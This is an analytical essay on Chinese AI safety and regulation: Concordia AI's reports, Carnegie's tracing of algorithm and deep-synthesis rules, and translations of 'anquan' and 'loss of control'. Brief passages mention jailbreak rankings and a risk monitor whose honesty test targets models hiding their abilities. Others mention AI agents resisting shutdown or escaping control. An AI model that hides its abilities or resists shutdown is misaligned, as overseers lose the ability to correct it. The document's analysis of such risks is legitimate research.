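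The scheme leaves out surveillance, the omission that the ASPI writers would care about most. The spring 2024 edition describes AI safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences, "such as accidents and misuse". Read literally, this covers a government that uses AI to track its citizens. But Concordia AI looked for misuse by hackers and terrorists, and the report's subjects don't include surveillance or repression.

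The reports discuss censorship under the name "content security". Zhou, Ng and Tse reported that China's first national standard on generative AI mostly concerned content. For example, it required checking at least 4,000 samples of training data, of which 96% had to pass. It mentioned long-term dangers like self-replication but set no concrete measures against them. In its review of 2024, Concordia wrote more plainly that the tests cover violations of "core socialist values" and that regulators must get access to a model before its release. The reports therefore tell readers that the state mainly enforces control of content, but they use the regulators' vocabulary, and a newcomer could easily mistake "content security" for spam filtering.

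Critics describe the same rules differently. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* cites research that found China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. In an article for the China Media Project, Colville adds that the Party's goals seriously constrain individual companies and scientists. Those constraints matter for Concordia's method because it draws much of its evidence from what these companies and scientists say in public.

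### Concordia's place in the field it measures

Concordia set out to build up AI safety in China as well as to describe it, and the two jobs overlap.

Some of the evidence in Concordia's reports comes from events it helped organize. The first edition cited in-depth discussion of frontier risks at the 2023 conference of the Beijing Academy of AI as a sign that the topic had become more mainstream. Concordia had co-hosted a full-day forum on safety and alignment there. In its review of 2024, Concordia listed its own forum at the World AI Conference among the signs that safety had risen on the agenda, though one forum makes little difference to a count of 15.

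The spring 2024 edition of *State of AI Safety in China* named one committee of a government-backed industry alliance as the most active on frontier safety. Concordia was deputy chief expert on that committee, as the report noted near the end of its slides. Concordia also wrote a framework for managing frontier risks with Shanghai AI Lab, which sets "red lines" and "yellow lines" as warning thresholds. The lab contributed to a tenth of the papers in Concordia's 2026 count. Nothing suggests that Concordia inflates this share, which anyone can check in the database, but it would be awkward for Concordia to write that its partner's research was poor.

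Concordia's standing abroad depends on its ability to explain China. Ng has contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and in October 2026 a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters and met technology companies in New York and Washington, according to a Politico report summarized in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026). Ng said the Americans especially wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. Tse has argued in print that China takes them seriously, and the trip's agenda included international coordination to slow development of powerful systems. If Concordia concluded that Chinese safety work was mostly for show, it would weaken its case for cooperation and probably receive fewer invitations.

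Concordia discloses part of this on a conflict-of-interest slide in the 2024 edition. The organization says it receives no government funding, advises on policy within China, and has taken consulting fees from companies there, none of them connected with the report.

### Is it promotion?

The charge has some merit where Zhou, Ng and Tse interpret their evidence. In the spring 2024 summary, they took China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement with France and the planned talks with Washington as signs of "growing convergence" among major powers, but governments sign such texts for many reasons. Elsewhere they reported a claim by Ant Group, a financial technology company, that nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics. They said that nobody could verify this, then suggested that Ant's role in writing an international security standard partly supported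 it, though that role is weak evidence of how many people work on ethics.

Concordia also tends to dwell on what Chinese rules could do. The first edition said that regulators could turn the algorithm registry toward frontier risks. Ng made the same argument in a talk a year later, giving the example of requiring companies to test whether a model helps to make biological weapons. The forecast is reasonable, but she also said that concrete tests for such dangers were lacking, and people who remember the talk as good news may forget this limitation.

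The findings are often unflattering. The same spring 2024 edition said that China's top leaders were promoting both development and safety "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues". The premier's annual work report did not mention advanced general AI. Three laboratories that had published details of their safety measures appeared to have done little about frontier risks. DeepSeek's technical paper named alignment with human values as its goal but described no tests of it against any safety benchmark.

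The clearest contrary evidence is the Frontier AI Risk Monitor, a platform on which Concordia compares models from Chinese and foreign developers. It uses existing benchmarks to score each model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and tracks a risk index for each area over time. Concordia summarized the first results, for the third quarter of 2025, in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. Of models from 15 developers, only OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families stayed at low risk throughout. Biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan models. Risk for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models had spiked in several areas before falling back. Loss-of-control risk also rose sharply for the Grok models of the American company xAI.

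By July 2026 the Monitor covered 47 models in five areas, and Chinese models still had weaker safeguards than the leading American ones. Cognitive Revolution reports that Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a safety research organization, reached a similar ranking in separate work on *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hardest to break, Google's and xAI's easier, and Chinese models easier still. Much of the gap between the countries is due to OpenAI and Anthropic, since the other American developers seem much closer to the Chinese ones. In its other 2026 updates, Concordia AI was pessimistic about the whole industry. It reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated, and in August that risk indices had risen severalfold.

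The scores have weaknesses. One of the Monitor's signals for loss of control is an honesty test, on the theory that a dishonest model might hide its abilities or intentions, but this is an indirect measure at best. The tests may also understate how well users in China are protected, since companies there often put a separate filter on top of the model. But the Monitor also found open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, to be about as safe as closed ones. That comparison favors open models, a Chinese specialty, because it leaves out how easily someone can remove the safeguards afterward.

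Even so, an organization that wanted to make Chinese AI look good would be unlikely to publish these rankings in Chinese and English, especially if it took fees from Chinese companies, as Concordia does. The Monitor is weaker evidence against the suspicion that Concordia promotes concern about AI risk in general, because alarming scores benefit any organization that works on safety.

A group in Beijing can also criticize companies more easily than the government, and Chinese law gives it reason to be careful. When Concordia criticizes the state, it usually notes what is missing. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference called the implementation of China's global governance plan unclear and the details of a proposed international AI organization vague. Months later, *AI Safety in China #23* found those details still sparse and observed that a new AI clause in the Cybersecurity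 Law created no legal requirements. The takeaways in the next issue pointed out that an official arms control paper discussed AI and chemicals but omitted AI's other weapons risks and its use in cyberattacks.

Concordia is similarly mild about unfulfilled safety commitments. Its review of 2024 said that the 17 companies' safety pledge matched international priorities, but that the details of implementation remained unclear and that how companies would carry it out was a critical question for 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* was later blunter about the separate commitments that developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit. It said that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

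Pessimists cite the reports too. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, argues that Chinese regulators routinely serve political or industry interests instead of their stated goals. For AI, it cites the 2025 edition's account of how the CAC and the science ministry enforce their rules.

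## How Carnegie traces Chinese AI rules back to their origins

Concordia's reports collect what Chinese institutions have published about AI safety, but rarely explain why a rule contains a particular clause. Carnegie's Matt Sheehan took up that question in a planned series of three papers. In the first, from July 2023, he called his approach "reverse engineering" and set out a general model of how China makes AI rules. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) then applied it to two regulations in detail.

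He argued that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers supplied much of the content of these rules, contrary to the common belief that Xi Jinping and a few other leaders dictate them. If he is right, foreign analysts can often anticipate new rules, and foreign ideas sometimes reach the people who draft them.

### Working backward from a finished rule

Sheehan starts with a rule China has already adopted and splits it into its terms and requirements. He then looks for where each one first appeared and who promoted it. The 2023 paper covers only national documents that mainly regulate AI or algorithms, so it leaves out privacy law, local rules and industrial policy. The 2024 paper covers only two regulations, both drafted by the CAC.

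One of them, signed on December 31, 2021, covers recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what people see in a news feed or a shopping app. Its text does not use the term "artificial intelligence". It requires companies to "actively transmit positive energy" and to adjust lists of trending topics by hand to match official values. Users gain the right to switch recommendations off, delete the tags that companies use to profile them, and demand an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their rights. Companies may not use algorithms for unfair competition or unreasonable price discrimination, and they must protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets.

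The other regulation, signed in November 2022, covers "deep synthesis", meaning text, images, audio and video that AI generates or alters. It bans fake news, makes providers review users' requests and the results, and requires a visible label on anything that might mislead the public. Both regulations require companies to file details with an algorithm registry if their product could sway public opinion or mobilize people.

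Sheehan started with a term in the title of the 2021 regulation, *suanfa tuijian* (算法推荐, "algorithmic recommendation"), which is distinctive enough to trace through the state press. From 2014 to 2016, business stories mentioned it in passing every couple of months. Around the end of 2016 it became more common, and several articles attacked Toutiao, a news app owned by ByteDance. The company's founder had just told a business magazine that Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, replied that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 its website ran three critical articles on three consecutive days, and the following April the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Sheehan concluded that the regulation grew out of the Party's fear of losing influence over which news people see.

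### The four layers of the policy funnel

Sheehan's *policy funnel* describes how such a problem becomes a rule. The first layer, which he calls real-world roots, contains changes in technology, business or society that create a problem, such as Toutiao's rise, and the conditions that limit how officials can respond. Xi's priorities and Party ideology come next and determine whether officials see a change as a problem at all. In the "world of ideas", scholars, think tanks, journalists and lobbyists debate remedies. Finally, the Party and state bureaucracies turn some of those remedies into binding rules.

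Sheehan thinks Xi sets the direction for AI policy and can veto anything, but did not manage the details of these rules. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other fields, but had not done so here. The rules are also not as uncompromising as policies Xi has run personally, such as the crackdown on private tutoring. This argument rests largely on what state media left out, but the omission is informative because they tend to give Xi credit.

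The fourth layer involves much bargaining. A bureau of the CAC leads the drafting and may consult more than 100 experts. The draft then goes to the CAC's other bureaus, to other ministries, to the public, and back to the ministries. China's antitrust regulator co-signed the final version of the 2021 regulation, which included a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices that was not in the draft. Sheehan infers that the regulator asked for the ban.

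He warns that ideas "pinball" back and forth between the layers. That is surely realistic, but it means almost any sequence of events fits the model. The funnel is therefore more useful as a list of places to look for a rule's origins than as a testable theory.

### The delivery workers

Sheehan and Du (2022) told the first of the two stories in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*, before the series began. China had about six million food delivery drivers. Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled about 98% of the market, and their algorithms assigned orders and set deadlines.

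In September 2020 *Renwu*, a magazine under a state-owned publisher, ran an investigation called "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". It drew on dozens of interviews and on the work of Chinese sociologists who had studied the drivers for years. Drivers described running red lights to avoid fines and being given routes that went against traffic or through walls. Within a month the article had more than three million views on the social media site Weibo. Meituan responded by adding eight minutes of "flexible time", and Ele.me let customers offer to wait five minutes longer, which critics said merely passed the problem to customers.

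The article's timing helped because the government was turning against its largest technology companies. Sheehan and Du suspect that a few years earlier it might have been too inflammatory to publish. But police detained drivers who tried to organize strikes.

In July 2021 seven agencies, including the CAC, told the platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to set deadlines and to use a "moderate algorithm" instead. A month later the CAC published a draft regulation on recommendation algorithms that included a clause on the pay and rest of workers directed by algorithms. Such a clause is odd for an agency that polices online content, but advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the public anger had prompted it. He adds that the CAC reacts to public anger more than other regulators do, because its job includes monitoring and censoring online discussion.

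Both companies then had to file with the registry. Meituan stated that its app shows customers the longest of four estimated delivery times. An engineering manager at one of the two companies told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Sheehan did not try to determine whether drivers were better off, but he mentions anecdotal evidence that their work remained grueling. More than a year after the July 2021 changes, Asian Labour Review's *Reining in the Giants?* reported that companies still treated drivers as independent contractors while their algorithms grew better at controlling them. The Next Web reports that newer Chinese rules go further and open the algorithm to collective bargaining.

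The 2024 paper is inconsistent about when the clause appeared. Sheehan first lists it among the changes made between the draft and the final version, but later places it in the August draft, as he and Du had done in 2022. If the clause was in the draft, the CAC took up the issue itself, but if it was added later, another ministry could have made it a condition of signing. Comparing the two published texts would show when it was added.

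### From "deepfakes" to "deep synthesis"

Deepfakes became a public issue in China in February 2019, when an internet user known as Face Change Bro replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from an old television series. Two months later a subcommittee of the legislature announced a ban on using technology to fabricate a person's likeness. That August a face-swapping app called Zao topped the download charts and drew complaints about privacy. By November the CAC and two other agencies had issued rules requiring labels on false audio and video made with AI. Officials and journalists called the problem *shendu weizao* (深度伪造), literally "deep forgery".

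Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, runs streaming services and makes video games, so it stood to gain from AI-generated media. In a May 2020 report, its research institute called the usual term "amateur and unscientific" and proposed *shendu hecheng* (深度合成), "deep synthesis", as a neutral replacement. The institute described the dangers of fraud and disinformation at some length but urged governments not to rush into regulation.

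According to Sheehan, the term "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before that report. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee still used the word "deepfakes" when it listed the subject among legal problems to solve by 2025. The CAC's draft regulation of January 2022 used "deep synthesis", and "deepfakes" appeared only in an accompanying article.

Sheehan writes that it "remains a mystery" how the term got into the draft. Tencent's lobbyists may have pushed for it, or officials may simply have picked it up. But in the paper's summary, he credits technology companies with "successfully nudging regulators" away from the old word, which is a firmer claim than the evidence supports. According to the record, Tencent did supply the word. It is harder to say whether its arguments persuaded anyone, since a regulator that wanted to cover all AI-generated content would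 have needed a broader word anyway.

If the report did influence the drafters, it may have backfired by broadening the regulation. Officials had been worried about face swaps, but the final regulation covers everything from generated text to image enhancement.

### What a reader can check

These accounts draw on official texts, searches of state media, Chinese scholarship, company documents and Sheehan's own interviews. The papers link to many of these sources, which makes the claims based on them much easier to check than the rest.

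| Claim | Evidence | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the two regulations require | Official texts, with links to English translations | Yes |
| The state press turned on recommendation algorithms in 2016–2017 | Searches of state media | Yes, with Chinese and a newspaper archive |
| Tencent brought "deep synthesis" into the policy debate | Tencent's report; searches of state media | Yes |
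| Delivery companies loosened their deadlines | Registry filings; an unnamed manager | Partly: the filings are public, but the algorithms are secret |
| The *Renwu* article led to the worker clause | Unnamed advisers | Only the order of events |
| Tencent's report influenced the regulation | The order of events | No |
| An expert cited New York City's list of algorithms to the CAC | An account of closed consultations | No |

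Readers can check most of Sheehan's claims about what happened, but they mostly have to trust his interviews for why it happened. He is usually open about this, except in the summaries, which tend to leave out the word "possible".

A larger problem is that Sheehan starts with finished rules, so he sees only the campaigns that affected the text. To learn how much public anger or corporate lobbying usually matters in China, someone would also have to collect the viral articles and industry reports that changed nothing. The two stories show that people outside the government can shape a rule, but not how often they do.

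### Loss of control took a different route

Both stories concern popular online products that alarmed the Party or angered the public. None of the requirements Sheehan traced covers loss of control, so he had no clause on that subject to trace back to its origins.

The idea also reached officials through other people. Sheehan's 2023 list of documents includes a set of ethical norms from September 2021, under which humans should keep control of AI. An expert committee connected to the science ministry issued the norms, rather than the CAC, the hub of Sheehan's model. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) described how concern about the most advanced systems came through leading AI thinkers, several of whom built CnAISDA, rather than through the regulators of online content.

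In hindsight, all this fits the funnel. The scientists belong in the world of ideas, and Xi's 2018 call for "controllable" AI belongs in the second layer. But an analyst following the two worked examples would have waited for a scandal, and Sheehan describes no scandal over loss of control. The closest parallel is the official response to OpenClaw in 2026, which followed a surge in popularity, as the response to Zao did in 2019.

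Sheehan's advice to watch technical committees carries over better. In 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance led by CAICT to set up a committee on AI and online content. The committee drafted pledges, standards and tests for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes two years before the first regulation. In his 2024 paper, Sheehan pointed to the alliance's new committee on AI safety and security, headed by the same CAICT official as the earlier one, as a guide to what regulators would do next. For loss of control, Carnegie's analysts have relied mainly on close reading of Party documents and TC260's framework. This method requires different skills and carries different risks of error.

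### The AI law and the third paper

At the end of his 2023 paper, Sheehan discussed the comprehensive AI law that the State Council had just announced it would prepare. He noted that the law had no firm deadline, but thought a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024 and that revisions would take another six to eighteen months. On that schedule, China would have finished the law by mid-2026.

The State Council planned to send a draft AI law to the legislature in 2024, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024). By 2025 the law was only a "preliminary review project" on the legislature's work plan, as BABL AI's *China’s National People’s Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development* describes it. In March 2026 the legislature's chairman promised more research on the law, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research,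 road traffic revisions* (2026).

According to a guide from the legal publisher Chambers, China has turned away from a single AI law and toward building on existing laws. More recent statements suggest that a single law is still under consideration. In its 2026 work plan, translated by the National Law Review, the State Council promises to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI. An official of the state planning agency made the same promise on November 3, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which also noted that China still had no unified national AI law. Three days later, the legislature ended a session in which it adopted several laws, including ones on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities. The AI measure reported in People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) was the ratification of an agreement to set up an international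 AI organization.

Sheehan had grown more cautious by February 2024, when he wrote that China was debating whether to have a general AI law at all. His other main forecast, that targeted rules would keep coming, has held up well, as with the CAC's regulation on AI companions. But the funnel offers no way to estimate timing. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on China's latest five-year plan writes that the state often puts off sweeping rules until a problem is highly visible and politically important, a simpler account that fits the delay better. On that view, a general AI law may be slow because narrow rules have dealt with each scandal as it arose.

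The third paper seems never to have appeared. In December 2026 the Carnegie Endowment's project page still featured the second, and neither that page nor Sheehan's personal website listed a third. It was to cover the 2023 regulation on generative AI, which would have been a harder test than either of the other two. The draft of April 2023 required both training data and a chatbot's answers to be "true and accurate", which Sheehan thought might be impossible for companies. The final version, published shortly after his first paper, was much less restrictive. Perhaps the scholars and companies who debated the draft won the argument. But leaders who had just seen ChatGPT may also have decided that China should not risk strict rules, in which case the decision came from the top. The published papers don't show which of these mattered more.

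### The authors' ties to the people they study

Sheehan lived in China from 2010 to 2016, reads and speaks Mandarin, and relies on interviews with Chinese officials' advisers and company staff. His co-director, Scott Singer, convenes Track II talks. According to his Carnegie profile, Singer was also lead writer of a report that informed California's law on frontier AI, the first such law in the United States. Both men need Chinese experts to keep talking to them, and Singer has also built much of his career on the view that advanced AI needs rules.

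Sheehan argues that debates abroad can nudge Chinese regulation, a conclusion that suits an organization that arranges dialogues. As examples, he notes that the sociologists behind the *Renwu* article cited American anthropologists and that Chinese articles on deepfakes cited American research, including a Carnegie video. These examples show that Chinese writers read American work, but only one foreign idea demonstrably reached the CAC's consultations, when an expert pointed to New York City's public list of the algorithms its agencies use. Sheehan suggests that this list may have inspired the algorithm registry. He also reports that a Chinese law professor had called for a registry in 2016, before the CAC took an interest, and that China already kept registries of books, building projects and websites. These precedents make a domestic origin the simpler explanation.

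Alex Colville writes in his China Media Project article that two scientists who contributed to the CAC's 2025 standard, the one he compares with the companies' safety pledge, also wrote a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. He names neither the scientists nor the paper, and he doesn't accuse Singer and Sheehan of hiding anything. He treats the overlap as further support for his reading of *anquan*. But it is awkward for analysts who stress shared concerns, because some of the Chinese scientists who discuss global risks with foreigners also help write rules for political control.

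Such contact probably improves the analysis. Advisers who took part in the drafting supplied the link between a 2020 magazine article and a 2021 labor clause, which only the dates connect in the official record. Someone who helped write the 2025 standard could likewise explain how much of a company's testing actually goes to political questions, which Colville could not learn from the text. Sheehan remained critical of the Chinese state despite his access. He calls information control the "overriding goal" of the rules he studied, describes the arrests of labor organizers, and writes that the rules protect citizens from companies but not from the party-state.

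Sheehan's use of personal contacts probably affects which people he hears from. Advisers who agree to meet a foreign researcher are likely to follow foreign debates and believe advice matters, and they have some reason to exaggerate their own part in shaping a rule. An official who thinks the Party leadership decided everything important has less to gain from such a meeting. Sheehan could reduce this problem without naming anyone by stating how many advisers he spoke to, what kind of institution each worked for, and whether any of them disagreed.

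## How translators handle "safety", "security" and "loss of control"

Chinese officials use the same word, *anquan* (安全), for national security (国家安全), cybersecurity (网络安全) and food safety (食品安全). Sheehan could trace "deep synthesis" to a single Tencent report because the term was new, but nobody can trace *anquan* to one source. An English translator usually has to choose between "safety" and "security", while a Chinese writer never does. A CSET translator's note gives a common distinction, in which safety is protection from accidental harm and security is protection from deliberate harm.

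The choice between "safety" and "security" matters more for AI than for food. In English, "AI safety" often suggests catastrophic risk, while "AI security" suggests hackers, stolen data or national defense. Much Chinese regulation fits neither word well. When a chatbot says something about Taiwan that the Party dislikes, nobody has attacked the system, and most people would not call the answer an accident. Translators can therefore use either word for rules that involve censorship.

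### How each translator chooses

Carnegie's analysts decide case by case which word to use. Sheehan writes "safety" or "security" where he thinks the context makes the meaning clear, and "safety/security" where it doesn't. This keeps the English readable, but anyone who sees "safety" alone is relying on his judgment. Concordia AI mostly writes "safety", which suits its focus on frontier risks, and uses "safety/security" for some tests and standards.

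Ding uses the slash far more often. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, he keeps it in all five categories of CAICT's tests, even in "AI-empowered safety/security capabilities". That category probably concerns using AI to protect other systems, which most English speakers would call security. The slash rarely misleads readers, but it leaves them to work out meanings that a translator could have made clear.

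DigiChina has used both "security" and "safety". Its *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) has "security" in the title, although the paper soon turns to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and many English readers would now call those worries safety concerns. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) uses "safety" because that is clearly the meaning at international AI summits. It adds that the word also recalls Xi's slogan about balancing development and *anquan*, which is usually translated there as "security".

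Official translators follow no fixed rule.

| Document | Official English for *anquan* in AI |
|---|---|
| Decision of a major Party meeting, July 2024 | "safety" |
| Company pledge, December 2024 | "safety" in the title; often "safety and security" in the text |
| National standard for generative AI, April 2025 | "security" |
| Successor to the pledge, July 2025 | mostly "security and safety" |

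Concordia pointed out that some earlier Party documents had used "security" where the July 2024 decision has "safety". That might reflect a change in thinking, but the national standard used "security" again the following year.

CSET chose "safety" for that standard, departing from the official English title, because it judged that the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems. Yet CSET (2025) also described an earlier draft as focused on preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, a focus few Americans would guess from the title "Basic Safety Requirements".

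### Controllable by whom?

*Kekong* (可控) means "controllable", but it doesn't specify who controls what. For years, Party leaders have called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan judged from the context that they mainly meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, rather than the technical safety of AI systems.

CAICT's *AI Risk Governance Report* (2024) cites the call in Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative to improve the *anquan*, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI technology. In Chinese, each of these nouns takes the suffix *-xing* (性), which works like "-ity" in English and marks a property of the technology. A translator can therefore be fairly confident that "controllability" here describes how the system behaves.

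*Shikong* (失控), literally "lose control", is an everyday word that also describes a skidding car. China Daily, a state newspaper, used both "loss of control" and "runaway risks" when it reported on the second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. Someone who searched English texts only for "loss of control" would miss "runaway risks".

The same search would also turn up passages about something else, such as the framework's warning, quoted by Sheehan and Singer, about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The concern there is that terrorists might learn dangerous things from an AI system that is working normally. Elsewhere the framework tells developers to keep final decisions with humans and to build in circuit breakers for extreme situations, which does concern people losing control of the AI itself. Sheehan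 and Singer add that an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's. An official may therefore see no need to say which kind of control he means.

### One clause from the companies' pledge

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge whose meaning can depend heavily on the translation of one word. Its Chinese title is 人工智能安全承诺, or "AI *anquan* commitments". The official English version, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), contains six promises: to set up safety teams, test models, protect data, secure infrastructure, be transparent and do research on frontier risks.

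CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (July 2025) builds on the pledge and prints the Chinese and English together. Its first commitment includes the clause 开源时采取相应的安全措施, literally "when open-sourcing, take corresponding *anquan* measures".

If the translator chooses "safety", the clause reads "take appropriate safety measures when releasing models openly". A company that meant this would check whether the model could help strangers build a weapon, and might decide not to release it. A foreign government could reasonably treat the promise as a starting point for talks on open models.

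Translated with "security", the clause becomes "take appropriate security measures when releasing models openly". The company would check the code for vulnerabilities, remove private data and make sure nobody had tampered with the files. These are ordinary good practices, but a company could follow them all and still publish a dangerous model. A Chinese regulator might also expect the company to keep banned political content out of a model that anyone can download. The Chinese clause allows all of these readings, so two companies could sign it with different duties in mind.

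The official English for this clause was "appropriate safety measures" in 2024 and "appropriate security and safety measures" in 2025. The English around it hardly changed, so the new wording may just be a translator's preference. The 2025 translation is loose elsewhere too. It renders "*anquan* governance" as "safety, security and governance", and changes a reference to earning the trust of society to "the trust of the international community".

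### Singer's "surprising consensus"

Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) compared the companies' pledge, signed a month earlier, with the commitments that mostly Western companies had made at the Seoul summit. Singer found similar and sometimes identical language on transparency, internal safety structures and *red-teaming* (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). He concluded that a "surprising consensus" on the need for safeguards had emerged among leading developers in both countries.

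Singer also listed differences. The Chinese pledge has more on data and infrastructure and a specific line on open-source models. The Seoul commitments center on *red lines*, the dangerous capabilities that a model must not reach, and on what a company will do if a model reaches them. He suggested that Chinese companies may have avoided red lines because their government did not want to appear to overregulate. The lack of red lines in the Chinese pledge weakens his conclusion considerably, since they are the part of the Seoul text that deals most directly with catastrophic risk.

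He also read more into the pledge than its English text supports. He wrote that companies promised in both documents to use red-teaming to identify "severe threats". The Chinese companies promised to test models before release, giving priority to general reasoning and performance in fields such as education, healthcare and law. They did not mention weapons or catastrophes, and came closest with a promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, alongside bias and discrimination. The 2025 successor omits that phrase but adds a promise to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios".

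Better evidence for Singer's view came later. Concordia AI reported that CAICT had asked the signatories for details of their safety teams and test data by March 15, 2025. CAICT cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies for managing severe risks when it encouraged companies to share their methods, so the organizers, at least, had more than censorship in mind.

### Colville's objection

In a July 2025 piece for the China Media Project, Colville inferred what the signatories meant by *anquan* from a generative AI standard that he dated to March and attributed to the CAC. The final text, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is dated April 25 and bears the names of the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The error barely weakens his argument, because TC260 managed the work under the CAC's guidance.

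His count of ten signatories is correct if it includes sister companies such as Alibaba Cloud. Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and iFlytek are also on the list of drafters. Two more signatories, Zhipu and SenseTime, had helped draft TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the standard's forerunner. Most of the companies therefore knew what regulators meant by *anquan* when they signed the pledge.

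The standard sorts 31 risks into five groups and suggests how many of the 2,000 test questions should cover each risk at a minimum.

| Group of risks | Risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | 40 |
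| **Total** | **31** | **1,130** |

Companies can divide the other 870 questions as they like. The first group, which Colville stresses, could make up as little as a fifth of a company's questions, and it also covers terrorism, violence and pornography. The standard's advice on keyword filters gives more weight to politics, with at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group and 100 for each type of discrimination. Colville calls the question bank a requirement, although it appears in an appendix of reference methods. This makes little difference in practice, because a company needs the regulator's approval to launch a chatbot.

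The 31 risks do not include loss of control or help with weapons. The 2024 forerunner warned of long-term dangers and of AI that helps to make biological or chemical weapons. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that do similar work to foreign AI safety institutes, noted that the first draft of the national standard left out the long-term risks. This omission supports Colville more strongly than the question bank does, because TC260 kept the political risks when it turned its guidance into a national standard. However, the forerunner covered both censorship and catastrophe under the same word. TC260 also addressed loss of control in its separate governance framework that September, so it may have divided the subjects between documents.

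Colville then tested three Chinese chatbots by asking them in English to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programs. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some programs but also promoted official ones. When he asked Zhipu's model about democratization in Taiwan, it answered that there had been none. These answers show that political control affects the finished product, even at Zhipu, which had signed both the Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledge.

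Colville's evidence does not show that the pledge is empty. Companies already had to pass political tests to launch a chatbot, so a pledge to do only that would have been largely redundant, though companies do sometimes promise what they already do. The pledge also does not prove that Chinese and Western developers share priorities, since it is voluntary, does not rank risks and sets no thresholds.

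Singer and Colville also disagree less than they appear to, because Singer found overlap in what companies promised, while Colville was asking what Chinese institutions put first. Sheehan had already told Colville in an interview, *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024), that the Party used to mean mostly ideological and content security by AI *anquan*. He thought a meaning closer to the Western one had begun to appear over the previous year.

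### Clues that help a translator decide

Fixed compounds are the easiest to translate. *Wangluo anquan* is cybersecurity and *shuju anquan* (数据安全) is data security, so "security" is right for the pledge's promises on data. In the preface to a January 2026 report, CAICT contrasts AI *anquan* with both terms, so a translator can infer that it means something broader than protecting networks and data.

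The other items in a list also help show what *anquan* means. When it appears with natural disasters and food and drugs, it probably refers to large accidents, but when it appears with "core socialist values", it includes political control. An official English version is weaker evidence, because it shows how the issuer wanted foreigners to read the text and may reflect several translators' habits.

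The best clue to a term's meaning is usually the measure the text calls for. A library of 10,000 keywords suggests the concern is forbidden speech, since it can't stop an AI agent that resists being shut down. A circuit breaker suggests the concern is such an agent, which it might stop, since it is a poor tool for censoring individual answers. For *kekong* and *shikong*, a translator should look for who is supposed to have control, and whether it is over the AI system, the supply of the technology or dangerous knowledge.

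These clues don't show how to translate the pledge's clause on open-source models. The clause contains no fixed compound and mentions no harm or measure, so "safety/security" is the most accurate translation, though it is awkward.

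## Texts written for Chinese readers and texts written for foreigners

When a Chinese text is ambiguous, it helps to know who its intended readers were. A *domestic-facing* text is mainly for Chinese officials and companies, and an *international-facing* text is mainly for foreigners.

Texts written for Chinese readers usually demand more work and money than texts written for foreigners. If the CAC expects a chatbot developer to prepare 2,000 test questions, the developer has to pay staff and accept a delay, and officials have to check the work. A Chinese diplomat who tells a summit that AI must stay under human control commits almost no resources. The test questions are therefore better evidence of what the party-state puts first.

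Officials say things for show at home as well as abroad, and a speech abroad can commit the whole government if Xi gives it. A risk may also be missing from binding rules because nobody knows how to test for it. Regulators can check a chatbot's answers for banned content far more easily than they can test whether a model would resist a shutdown.

### How to tell who a text is for

| Sign | Suggests Chinese readers | Suggests foreign readers | How it can mislead |
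|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Regulator or standards committee | Foreign ministry, or a body set up to meet foreigners | Regulators also run international conferences |
| Occasion | Domestic policy event | Summit or United Nations meeting | The date may be a habit |
| Language | Chinese only | English only | Many domestic texts come with a translation |
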